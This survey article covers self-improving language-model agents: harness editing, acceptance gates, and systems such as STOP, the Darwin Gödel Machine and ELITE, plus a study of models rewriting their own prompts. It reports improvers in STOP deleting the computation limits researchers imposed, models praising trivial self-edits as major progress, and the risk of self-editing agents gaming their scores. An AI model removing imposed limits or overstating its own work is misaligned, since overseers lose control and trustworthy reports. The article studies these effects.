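# Structured and free-form self-improvement in language-model agents

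## How an agent improves itself, and where limits can be set

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, such as running a search or editing a file, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes a task. Some agents also change their own instructions, tools, memory or code between tasks so that later attempts go better. Here, self-improvement means an agent changing the software around the model while the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine what text it produces, stay fixed. The term is also used more broadly to include retraining the model.

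Designers disagree about how much freedom to give an agent. In free-form rewriting, the agent may replace any part of a prompt, program or memory with any text. In structured self-improvement, the designer limits what the agent may edit, the form or size of an edit, or which edits are kept. Most working systems fall between the two.

### The model and its harness

The harness is everything around the model that shapes the agent's behaviour: prompts, tools, memory and control code. The textbook formula is that an agentic LLM equals an LLM plus a harness (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the harness into four parts. The first assembles the text the model receives at each turn, including instructions, stored memories and a shortened history. The second controls how many turns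 the agent gets, when it plans and when it acts. The third, an action interface, converts the model's output into real commands and trims the results. The fourth checks the work when the agent tries to stop.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, who call the harness a scaffold, write the agent at step t as a pair, the model's weights and the scaffold, with a time index on both because either may change. When the weights stay fixed, the model needs no index, and the pair simplifies to

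A(t) = (model, harness(t)).

Only the harness changes from one step to the next. An improvement step takes the harnesses so far and what the agent learned by running, and produces harness(t+1). The change has to last beyond the current task. Adding a line to the agent's standing instructions changes A itself, while revising a plan after reading a web page changes only the agent's working state, which disappears when the task ends.

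A model only maps input text to output text, so the same weights can behave very differently in different harnesses. Ren and colleagues describe several ways a harness edit can change behaviour. An edit can change the text that goes into the model, add or remove actions (for instance, by supplying a new tool), or change how the harness converts output into action. For example, if the model writes a command to delete a file, the file is deleted only if the harness has a command shell.

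### The loop

Systems differ in detail, but a full cycle of self-improvement has six steps.

1. Run tasks. The agent works through a batch, and the harness saves a record of each attempt, usually called a trace.
2. Diagnose. Often this is the job of a critic, a model call that examines the agent's output or record of actions and says what went wrong. Some systems use ordinary code instead and group failures by error message.
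3. Propose an edit. The agent's own model may write it, or a stronger one.
4. Apply the edit, preferably to a copy.
5. Test the changed agent, ideally on tasks other than those that prompted the edit.
6. Keep the edit or discard it.

Diagnosis is hard because some failures have nothing to do with the harness. Shah and Kathrotia give a rule for coding agents. If the model's reasoning identifies the right fix but the run fails because the editing tool rejected the patch, the harness is at fault. If every tool call runs cleanly but every retry fails on the logic of the problem, the loop should not propose a change to the harness, because the model lacks something a harness cannot supply.

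The last two steps are the ones that designers most often simplify or skip. An acceptance gate is the test an edit must pass before it replaces the current version. Its main purpose is to catch regressions, meaning losses of performance on something the agent could do before the edit. Regressions come easily because the parts of a harness depend on one another. A new filter that shortens tool output, to take Shah and Kathrotia's case, may cut the very error report that a later check has to read. They state the aim of the whole loop as a constrained maximisation: find the harness h with the highest expected rate of solved tasks, subject to

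E[C] ≤ B and G(h, h₀) = 1,

where C is the amount of text the agent processes per task, B a cap on it, h₀ the starting harness and G the gate. G equals 1 only if the new code actually runs during testing and performance has not fallen on a set of tasks kept aside for validation. Whether anyone can meet that condition over many rounds is unsettled; Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, list harness improvement without regression among the field's open problems.

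Tasks for running and testing mostly come from public test sets, and five of them recur in this literature:

- *SWE-bench* (2023): fix a reported fault in a real codebase, with 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects.
- *ALFWorld* (2020): carry out household tasks in a text game that mirrors a simulated home.
- *WebShop* (2022): find and buy a product that fits a written request, among more than 1.1 million real products.
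- AppWorld: complete errands by writing code that operates nine simulated everyday apps, such as Gmail and Spotify; *Position* (2026), an argument for agents that evolve, gives the size as 750 tasks.
- ARC-AGI: infer a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The second version keeps the format and needs longer reasoning, about 300 seconds for a human against 30, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

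Public test sets become less reliable over time. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) withdrew the company's support for this human-checked subset of SWE-bench, citing flawed tests and leakage into training data. A comparison of two harnesses around the same model is still partly valid, since both versions had the same exposure, but the absolute scores mean less.

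### One fault, two repairs

Suppose a research agent has to find the year a small-town library opened. It searches for the library's name, gets ten results without a date, and repeats the same query until it runs out of turns. The critic reads the trace and reports the repetition.

In a free-form repair, the model replaces the old prompt with a new one, with instructions to vary the queries, try local newspapers and answer after five searches. This works on the library question. But the old prompt was two pages long, and one line required two independent sources for every date. Nothing in the failed trace concerned sources, so the new prompt omits that line, and the agent begins to give some wrong dates. The five-search limit also cuts off harder questions that used to take nine. A developer who notices the drop has to compare two entire prompts and cannot see which new sentence stopped the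 loop. The loop may also return, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

A structured repair keeps the old prompt unchanged and adds one checking step. Before each search, a few lines of code compare the query and the last results with earlier ones. After three matches, the code blocks the search and requests a different approach. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early self-improving agent with nearly the same trigger. That agent stopped to review its attempt when the same action had produced the same response for more than three cycles, or when it had taken more than 30 actions.

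The check can also fail, though in narrower ways. It stops an agent that has good reason to repeat itself, such as one reloading a page while waiting for an update, and it misses an agent that changes one word in each query. If the underlying problem is that the search tool cannot reach the local newspaper's archive, the check only makes the agent fail sooner. And if a harness gains a patch like this for every failure, some of the patches will eventually conflict.

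Either repair could go through an acceptance gate. Rerunning a few dozen questions that the agent used to answer would probably expose the five-search limit, but it would expose the missing rule about sources only if some of those questions depended on that rule.

### Three dials

"Structured" and "free-form" are therefore the ends of a range, and a designer moves along it by setting three separate dials.

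| Dial | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may edit | Prompt, tools, memory, control code, even the procedure that makes the edits | One module or one prompt section, with the rest frozen |
| Form and size of an edit | Any replacement text of any length | One small operation from a fixed list, or a maximum number of edits per update |
| Which edits stay | All of them | Only those that pass a gate |

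A system can set strict limits on one aspect of self-improvement and loose limits on another. EvoFSM, for example, restricts a research agent's edits to small operations on a state machine, but that restriction does not determine how to test them. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) makes a related division into search space (which agents a method can represent), search algorithm (how the method explores them) and evaluation function (how it scores them). In this scheme, the size of an edit falls under the search algorithm rather than having its own category.

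Shah and Kathrotia tested settings near both ends. They kept Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed, started it in a bare 142-line harness, and had an outside model, Gemini 4 Carbon, edit the harness. They then tested the agent on 40 SWE-bench tasks that had not been used in the search. With the original harness, the agent solved 2. One method rewrote all four parts of the harness at once, with no gate, and the agent then solved 17 tasks, using an average of 451,600 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. The other method edited one part at a time under a gate and a token cap, and the agent then solved 16, using an average of 46,700 tokens per task. When they moved both harnesses unchanged to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, the agent solved 12 tasks with the fully rewritten harness and 15 with the gated one.

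The rise from 2 to 16 or 17 is good evidence that a harness can matter a great deal with the weights fixed. The two methods tied on accuracy, since a difference of one task in 40 means nothing and a difference of three means little. The gap in cost is too large to dismiss. Part of it comes from a single edit in the full rewrite, which raised the limit on turns from 12 to 28. The gated method also produced an edit that raised the limit, to 18, but the gate rejected it because accuracy on the validation tasks dropped and token use exceeded the cap. It is impossible to tell which restriction accounts for the lower cost, because the two methods differed on all three dials at once and the gated method used 100 trial runs during its search, while the full rewrite used 24.

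Strict limits on what a method can edit can also do harm. Shah and Kathrotia tested another method that could edit only a text file of rules. The first rule it wrote forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested patch. The agent kept finishing early anyway, and on one of the two software projects the share of such exits rose from 15% to 30%. It solved 1 of 40 tasks. Fixing the problem required code to block the exit, which the method could not add.

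### From proof to trial

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest rule for keeping an edit, which is also one of the oldest. A program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its rewards, its own starting code and what its designer knows about the environment. The searcher generates candidate rewrites paired with attempted proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now gives higher expected future reward than leaving the code as it is. The program then makes the change, which may replace the searcher itself. Leaving the code as it is would include continuing to search and perhaps finding something better, so a rewrite that passes the test must also be better than waiting for a later one. Schmidhuber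 therefore calls it globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

This design leaves the first two dials fully open and sets the third as tight as logic allows, so the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements have no proof in any such system, and limits on time and memory rule out many more proofs. Language-model agents cannot meet this standard of proof in practice. The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests its rewrites instead. The paper notes that a testing tool that helps in one setup may confuse the agent in another.

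The language-model systems of 2023 and 2024 already relied on trial and error rather than proof. In Reflexion, an actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a critic writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which goes into memory for the next attempt. Only the memory changes. It usually holds one to three reflections, and the system doesn't test whether a given reflection helps. On ALFWorld, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of retries. Because it was retrying the same tasks, this result measures recovery from failure and is little evidence of how the agent would do on new ones.

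*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves a population of prompts. It picks two at random, scores each on 100 training questions, and replaces the lower-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other. It uses nine fixed kinds of mutation. In the simplest, the model receives a mutation prompt M joined to a task prompt P and writes a new task prompt, P′ = LLM(M + P). The mutation prompts evolve as well. On a set of school mathematics problems, the evolved prompt scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for an earlier automatic method. That prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Few people would have thought to write it, and it is unclear from the wording why it works.

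Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, moved from prompts to code. Their "improver" is a program that takes a solution s, a scoring function u and a language model L, and returns a better solution. Its own score û is the average result it achieves over a set of tasks. The program then works on itself:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L).

The previous improver receives its own source code as the program to improve. With GPT-4, the average score rose over the first few rounds on a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy data, and an improved improver also beat the original on five other tasks. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models, performance fell even though the loop was the same, so trial and error did not protect against poor edits. When Zelikman and colleagues put limits on computation in the improver's prompt, later versions of the improver removed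 them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver was not rewriting.

In Hu and colleagues' system, a "meta agent" writes whole new agents in code, tests them and stores each in an archive with its score. The meta agent improves other agents but never itself. The discovered agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 on a mathematics test. The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones. In a run on small ARC puzzles, the best agent combined ideas from the fifth, eleventh and twelfth rounds, none of which had scored well at first. A gate that admitted only immediate gains would have excluded those ideas.

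## Letting an agent rewrite its own prompt and judge the result

Promptbreeder, STOP and the meta agent optimized a score that a person had chosen. Without such a score, the loop depends on the model's own judgment of its edits. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) studies this case with six models. Each could replace its whole system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), invent its own tests and decide when to stop.

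Every run began with an empty prompt. In each round the model read its current prompt, drafted a replacement of any length, and held test conversations with a copy of itself running under the draft. It could then commit the draft as the next version, abandon it and write another, or end the run by declaring that it had converged. Even when the prompt was empty, the model had other influences on its behavior, because providers train their models to act as assistants and may add hidden instructions of their own.

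Stroganov used three instructions. One set no goal, one was to create a happier version of the model, and one was to create a better version, with the model free to define "better". In all three, Stroganov told the model that it could stop. Each model ran three times with each instruction, for a total of 54 runs. The default limit was 20 rounds, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 to see whether it would reach a natural stopping point beyond the limit.

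### Which models stop

| Model | Stopped, no goal | Stopped, "happier" | Stopped, "better" | Test conversations per round | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 14.1 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 18.4 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5.0 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5.3 | 43.8% |
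| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2.8 | 3.6% |

The two Claude models stopped in all 18 of their combined runs, 14 of them by the third version. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine runs, and the extended run was still going at version 101. Grok-4's three unfinished runs ended at version 18 or 19 because they hit the provider's limit on text length. Across all models, 15 of 18 runs stopped when the instruction gave no goal, but only 7 of 18 stopped when the goal was to become better. With three runs per cell, one different outcome changes a cell's rate by 33 percentage points, so the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is much more reliable than any single cell's rate.

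The models that stopped also tested more and rejected more of their own drafts. Opus committed 25 of its 88 drafts, while GPT-4o committed 243 of 252. But strict self-testing did not always lead to stopping. Gemini-3 Pro rejected nearly half its drafts and rarely stopped. When asked for a better version, Grok-4 reused old test questions in later rounds 37 times, more than any other model, and never stopped.

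The tests also differed in content. GPT-4o's follow-up questions mostly opened new topics, moving from joy to challenges to mindfulness, while Opus's probed the previous answer. In one conversation, the copy complained that its prompt kept repeating the word "sycophancy". Opus replied that the word did not appear in the prompt, and the copy withdrew the claim.

A language model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time, yet Stroganov found that none of the 631 notes and declarations from the "better" runs considered that a test result might be a fluke. The Claude models decided to stop and GPT-4o decided to continue based on the same kind of evidence, one conversation per test.

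When an agent stops revising its prompt early, the prompt may be good enough, or the tests may have been too weak to find its faults. In *RefineBench* (2025), a test of how well models revise their answers, most models stopped revising after three or four turns, though even the best model's score was still below 32%.

### How a run continues without improving

GPT-4o changed the wording of its prompt but kept the structure. Its prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the long run. Between versions 49 and 50, it kept the same eight sections but replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", "Adaptive" with "Dynamic" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering". In its note on the change, the model described it as a "remarkable evolution".

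When Grok-4 revised its own prompt to become better, it added values one keyword at a time. In one round, its only change was to add the phrase "health literacy" to a single bullet point. Grok-4 described this edit in its note as "a genuine step forward".

When the goal was happiness, GPT-5.1 kept adding permissions to its prompt, such as permission to be glad that it exists, to like how it works, and to relax into its constraints. Its prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800. The list never looked complete because there is always something else to permit.

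Gemini-3 Pro kept renaming itself. In one of its happiness runs, it replaced the Weaver with the Gardener, reasoning that a tapestry is dead and does not grow, and then replaced the Gardener with the Resonator because gardening implied effort. The names recurred every four or five versions. Each new prompt started from a fault in the last persona, so under this procedure the model could never judge a persona adequate.

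To measure how much a prompt changed between versions, Stroganov used Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Take two one-line prompts built from GPT-4o's substitutions:

- A: "Offer enhanced empathy, adaptive learning and innovative ethics."
- B: "Offer unbounded empathy, dynamic learning and pioneering ethics."

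Each has eight distinct words. They share five (offer, empathy, learning, and, ethics) and have 11 in total, so J = 5/11, or about 0.45. GPT-4o's median for successive versions was between 0.43 and 0.55, depending on the instruction. Gemini-3 Pro's persona changes mostly scored between 0.19 and 0.35. Grok-4's one-keyword edits and many of GPT-5.1's additions scored above 0.9.

Runs that never stopped thus occurred at both extremes of overlap. A rule that halts the loop once overlap stays above 0.95 would have stopped two of Grok-4's three "better" runs by about the tenth version, but would never have stopped GPT-4o. Overlap also doesn't measure changes in meaning. In a prompt with 150 distinct words, inserting "never" before "cite two sources" reverses the instruction but still gives an overlap of 150/151, or 0.99.

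Language models do not always revise endlessly. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 conference abstracts ten times each while keeping every claim and number. Measured by edit distance, roughly the share of characters that changed from one version to the next, all 50 abstracts settled. With randomness in the model's output set to the minimum, the text stopped changing altogether after an average of 2.6 rounds. An abstract has fixed content, so there is little left to change once the sentences are clean. A request to become "better" has no such end point, which is probably why four of Stroganov's six models kept revising.

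Repeating a vague request for improvement can also make the work worse. In *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025), such requests led first to a plausible solution, then to drift, and finally to a dead end. Ideas became repetitive, code grew uncontrollably complex, and mathematical work turned into confident defence of bad logic.

### Did the committed changes help?

Stroganov ran a blind audit on a sample of commits from the "better" runs. For each commit, the model answered one of its own earlier test questions twice, once under the old prompt and once under the new. The same model, running under the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. It judged every pair in both orders, and Stroganov counted a verdict only if it chose the same answer both times, otherwise recording the two answers as indistinguishable. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer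 available by then, which left 76 comparisons across five models.

| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The GPT-4o row covers commits from the first to the 96th, and none produced a difference that survived swapping the order of the answers. The judge could be part of the reason. Among four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of forced choices. But even at 53%, 20 reversals in a row would occur about three times in a million if the comparisons were independent. Either GPT-4o's successive prompts yielded nearly equivalent answers, or GPT-4o has an unusually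 strong tendency to pick by position. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing GPT-4o on pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

Discarding the verdicts that changed with the order of the answers loses little information. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), such verdicts matched the reference answer 47% to 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Verdicts that stayed the same matched it only 60% to 69% of the time, so each remaining entry in the table is weak evidence on its own. GPT-5.1's score of 8 against 3 suggests that its prompts got worse as they grew longer, and the judge did tend to prefer the older, more concise answers. But chance alone would produce a split at least that bad about one time in nine.

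Opus's good result comes mostly from its first commit, where the old prompt was empty. Across all five models, the self-written prompt beat the empty one in 9 of 16 such comparisons, lost in 5, and was indistinguishable in 2. There are only six comparisons for later edits by the two Claude models. The new prompt won two, the old prompt won two, and two were indistinguishable. The audit provides much evidence about models that kept editing, but almost none about whether the others were right to stop.

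It is also the only measure of behaviour in the study. Stroganov found that clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as stated values in most of each model's runs, and that GPT-4o's prompts kept this vocabulary past the hundredth version. These findings describe only the wording of the prompts. The answers could become no more honest, or even less honest, while every version of the prompt listed honesty as a value.

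### The same habit, scored on real tasks

The audit always used the model under study as the judge, and newer models have since superseded all six. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the outside score that the audit lacked and uses later models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. It studies skills, which are short documents of expert instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. Six models each rewrote such skills 30 times, looking for problems and fixing them without any tests. Guo and colleagues then ran agents with the rewritten skills on 87 tasks that a program could check.

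The average pass rate fell from 40.2% with the experts' originals to 25.7%. All six models did worse, and about half of the loss came with the first rewrite. To see what had been lost, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. The models were much more likely to keep expert content that they also wrote on their own. Content that appeared in all ten skills survived 30 rewrites 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for content that appeared in none. Restoring only the lost content that appeared in none of the ten recovered 8.8 percentage points, while restoring the rest of the lost content recovered 4.4.

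The set-up is harsher than Stroganov's, since the models could neither test nor stop, but it suggests why a self-written prompt made so little difference compared with an empty one. A model that starts from nothing and draws only on itself has no outside knowledge to add. *SkillsBench* (2026), which supplied Guo and colleagues' tasks, offers a closer parallel. In three set-ups, agents that wrote their own skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below agents with no skills, while expert-written skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

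### Would an outside test have stopped the churn?

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave a model six rounds to edit a coding agent's harness along with its own, and chose the final version by its score on 50 separate validation tasks. When the model could only read records of past attempts, none of its versions beat the starting one, so the original was kept. One edit had caused errors in 13 of the 50 validation runs, and the model ended by writing that its versions differed in score "for reasons I cannot see". In a second run, the model could try a draft on a real task before submitting it, and the agent's success rate on new tasks rose from 34% to 41%. Each setting was run only once, but the results fit the idea that a final test blocks bad edits and trial runs help a model write good ones.

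An outside test can be very selective. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks, kept only four edits in 32 rounds. Such tests are also noisy, and *SAGE* (2026) describes gates that accept edits that were just lucky. Out of 100 edits with no real effect, a few would pass by chance.

Many tasks have no program to check them, so the judge may have to be a model after all. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, work out when that can succeed for questions with a single right answer. They assume that a judge without an answer key in effect solves the problem itself and checks for agreement. If it solves a share c of problems with k possible answers each, the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is at most

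1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

With four options, a judge that is right 25% of the time scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and one that is right 70% of the time can reach 0.8. The formula does not apply to most of Stroganov's test questions, which were open-ended requests with no single answer.

A model judge can still be useful if it compares results directly. In *Self-Supervised Skill Optimization* (2026), the old and new versions of a skill run on the same tasks, a model compares the outputs, and the new version is kept only if it wins on a separate set of tasks. On tasks with definite answers, this method came close to the best method that had the answer key, and sometimes beat it. GPT-4o, by contrast, never tried the same question on two versions of its prompt in the same round in its 531 test conversations under the "better" instruction.

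## Letting an agent rewrite its own code

An agent that edits its own program can damage itself more than one that edits its prompt, because a single bad line can stop it from working. But such damage is easy to detect. A program with a missing import crashes within seconds, whereas an agent with a worse prompt still produces fluent answers. Coding tasks also come with tests, so no model has to judge the result. Coding agents have therefore become the usual subject for experiments in free-form rewriting.

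### An archive of agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with one simple coding agent. The agent has a command shell and an editor that can only view or replace whole files. Each round of the search has five steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
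2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own source code, and the result is a child agent.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. If the child compiles and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise, the system discards it.

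The agent may change any of its own code, by any amount. The archive and the rule for picking parents lie outside that code, so the agent cannot change them.

In the original experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits for 80 rounds. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. These scores are now out of date because much stronger models have replaced the ones in the experiment. The agent made sensible engineering changes, such as letting its editor replace a matching piece of text instead of a whole file, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

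Zhang and colleagues tested the design with two control runs. In one, they removed the archive, so that each new agent built on the latest working version, and the system made very little progress on SWE-bench. In the other, the original agent made every edit, and the score rose early and then levelled off. In the full system, as in Hu and colleagues' archive, the best agent had weaker versions among its ancestors. Two of them, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents.

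### Scoring a lineage by its descendants

DGM favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that an agent that solves more tasks will also produce better children. But *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) found that, on SWE-bench tasks, the score DGM used to pick parents had a correlation of only 0.29 with the best score an agent's descendants later reached.

Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants:

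value of a lineage = passes in the lineage / (passes + failures in the lineage).

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 3 of 10 each, while agent B passes 5 of 10 and its children pass 7 and 6. DGM would tend to pick A as the next parent because its own score is higher. HGM would tend to pick B because B and its children have passed 18 of 30 tests, against 12 of 30 for A and its children. For each agent, HGM draws a random number from a range centred near the lineage's pass rate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wide when the lineage has few tests behind it, so lineages with little testing can still be picked.

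HGM also separates creating agents from testing them. DGM gives every new child a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine. HGM tests one agent on one task at a time and creates a new agent only when

N^0.6 ≥ number of agents so far,

where N is the number of tests to date. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

Wang and colleagues prove that the system could reproduce the decisions of the proof-based machine in *Goedel Machines* if it had the exact value of every lineage instead of an estimate. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. The pooled estimate correlated at 0.78 with later improvement when well-tested agents counted for more, and at 0.51 when all agents counted equally. The figures for DGM were 0.29 and 0.41, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on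 the weighting. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that the estimate depends on the search that produced the descendants, so a good agent will look poor if a few of its children happen to turn out badly.

HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The clearer benefit was in computing time, since HGM used 517 CPU-hours and DGM used 1,231.

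### Making the improver editable

The agent in DGM also cannot change the handwritten procedure that turns the logs into an instruction for the next edit. This matters little in coding, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. It matters more for tasks such as judging research papers, where getting better at the task doesn't make the agent better at editing itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore puts the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes improvements into one program that can edit both. In the main experiments, the rules for picking parents and scoring agents stayed fixed.

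The researchers ran each method five times. The typical score rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, a gain similar to DGM's, and from 0% to 71.0% on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper. On the prediction task, DGM stayed at 0% with its coding instructions and reached 59.0% after the researchers rewrote them by hand for this task. The difference between 59.0% and 71.0% was not statistically significant. The starting score of 0% also exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format.

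A separate experiment tested whether the improver had got better. The researchers took programs that had evolved on paper review and robot training and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the improver fixed and let each one generate 50 agents. The evolved improver, starting from the original task-solving code, raised accuracy by 62 percentage points. The original improver typically achieved no gain, and only 10 points when paired with the evolved task-solving code, so nearly all the benefit came from the evolved improver. It had acquired habits such as keeping notes. In one note, it wrote that version 55 had the best accuracy but rejected too many papers, and recommended combining it with the more balanced version 64.

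Few studies make this comparison. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 26 studies that claimed a better improver and found that only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that even in *Hyperagents*, runs with equal numbers of candidates may have used unequal resources. The evolved improver's advantage also faded with time. In runs of 200 rounds in which the improver could keep changing, programs that began with the evolved improver reached 64% and those that began with the original reached 61%, a difference that was not significant. The evolved improver seems to have saved time without clearly raising the final score, and Zhang and colleagues say that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

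### Merging changes without scoring them

DGM, HGM and the hyperagents learn which agents to build on by running them on tasks, often hundreds of times. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a system that skips those runs and decides what to keep by reading code.

In each generation, a model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. It then writes seven proposals together. Each must name a specific limitation in the code, one mechanism to fix it, and the conditions for calling the fix complete. The agent implements each proposal separately, starting from the same parent, to produce seven children.

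A script then checks that each child's code has changed, that it compiles and loads its tools, and that the changes are confined to permitted files. The agent reads summaries of the children that pass, picks one to three, and studies their code in full. It looks for mechanisms that work together, duplicate each other or conflict, and for any that are unfinished or too complicated. It then adds the compatible mechanisms to the unmodified parent, producing a single new version. A second script runs this version through a few prepared scenarios and checks that every tool call gets a reply, messages arrive in the right order, and the run ends. If the new version fails, the parent stays for the next generation.

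One merge combined two repairs to the command shell. The first child could report a command's exit code, the number that signals success or failure, but it timed out on long output. The second could return 100,000 lines of output but no exit code. The merged version could return both the exit code and long output. Merging can also remove a fault, as it did in another generation. One child tolerated small mismatches when replacing text, so when told to replace "timeout_s", which was not in the file, it overwrote "timeout_ms". The merged version tolerated only differences in trailing spaces. A system that could only accept or reject the whole child would have had to keep the fault or lose the repair.

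Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with DGM and HGM using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent. DGM and HGM used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of repository-level coding problems, to guide their searches. ELITE received no task results. The final agents then attempted those 60 tasks, plus 50 from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot that none of the searches had used. The scores are averages of three complete runs.

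| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task runs during search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE, DGM and HGM scored within two tasks of one another. On the other two sets, DGM and HGM stayed close to the starting score, while ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 percentage points. Each of the three ELITE runs beat all six DGM and HGM runs on both sets, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the advantage. Its size is less certain, because all the runs used the same 50 tasks on each set, and the SWE-bench Verified tasks came from only two software projects, Django and Sphinx.

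The evidence from a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, was weaker. ELITE scored 45.6% on SWE-bench Pro, below DGM (50.0%) and HGM (48.3%). It still transferred best to SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, but it led HGM by only 2.7 and 3.3 points, which is less than two tasks on each benchmark. DGM and HGM also had only one run each.

The times in the table depend partly on how much work each system did in parallel. DGM made one edit at a time, HGM had 20 workers, and ELITE built up to seven children at once. But parallel work cannot explain why ELITE also processed far fewer tokens, about 80 million compared with 2.1 billion for HGM and 2.9 billion for DGM.

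### Overfitting to the selection tasks

When a search picks agents by their scores on a fixed set of tasks, the chosen agents' scores overstate their ability, partly because of luck. For example, if 20 agents would each solve half of all tasks in the long run and each attempts 60, the best of them will score about 62% on average, although no agent is better than another. Some later systems use statistical tests to screen out such lucky results.

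The search can also find changes that really help on the selection tasks but not on others, such as a routine that suits the layout of one project. DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on SWE-bench Pro, which is hard to explain by luck alone, so narrow adaptation is the more likely reason the gains did not carry over. An agent that edits its own code may also learn to raise its score without getting better at the tasks.

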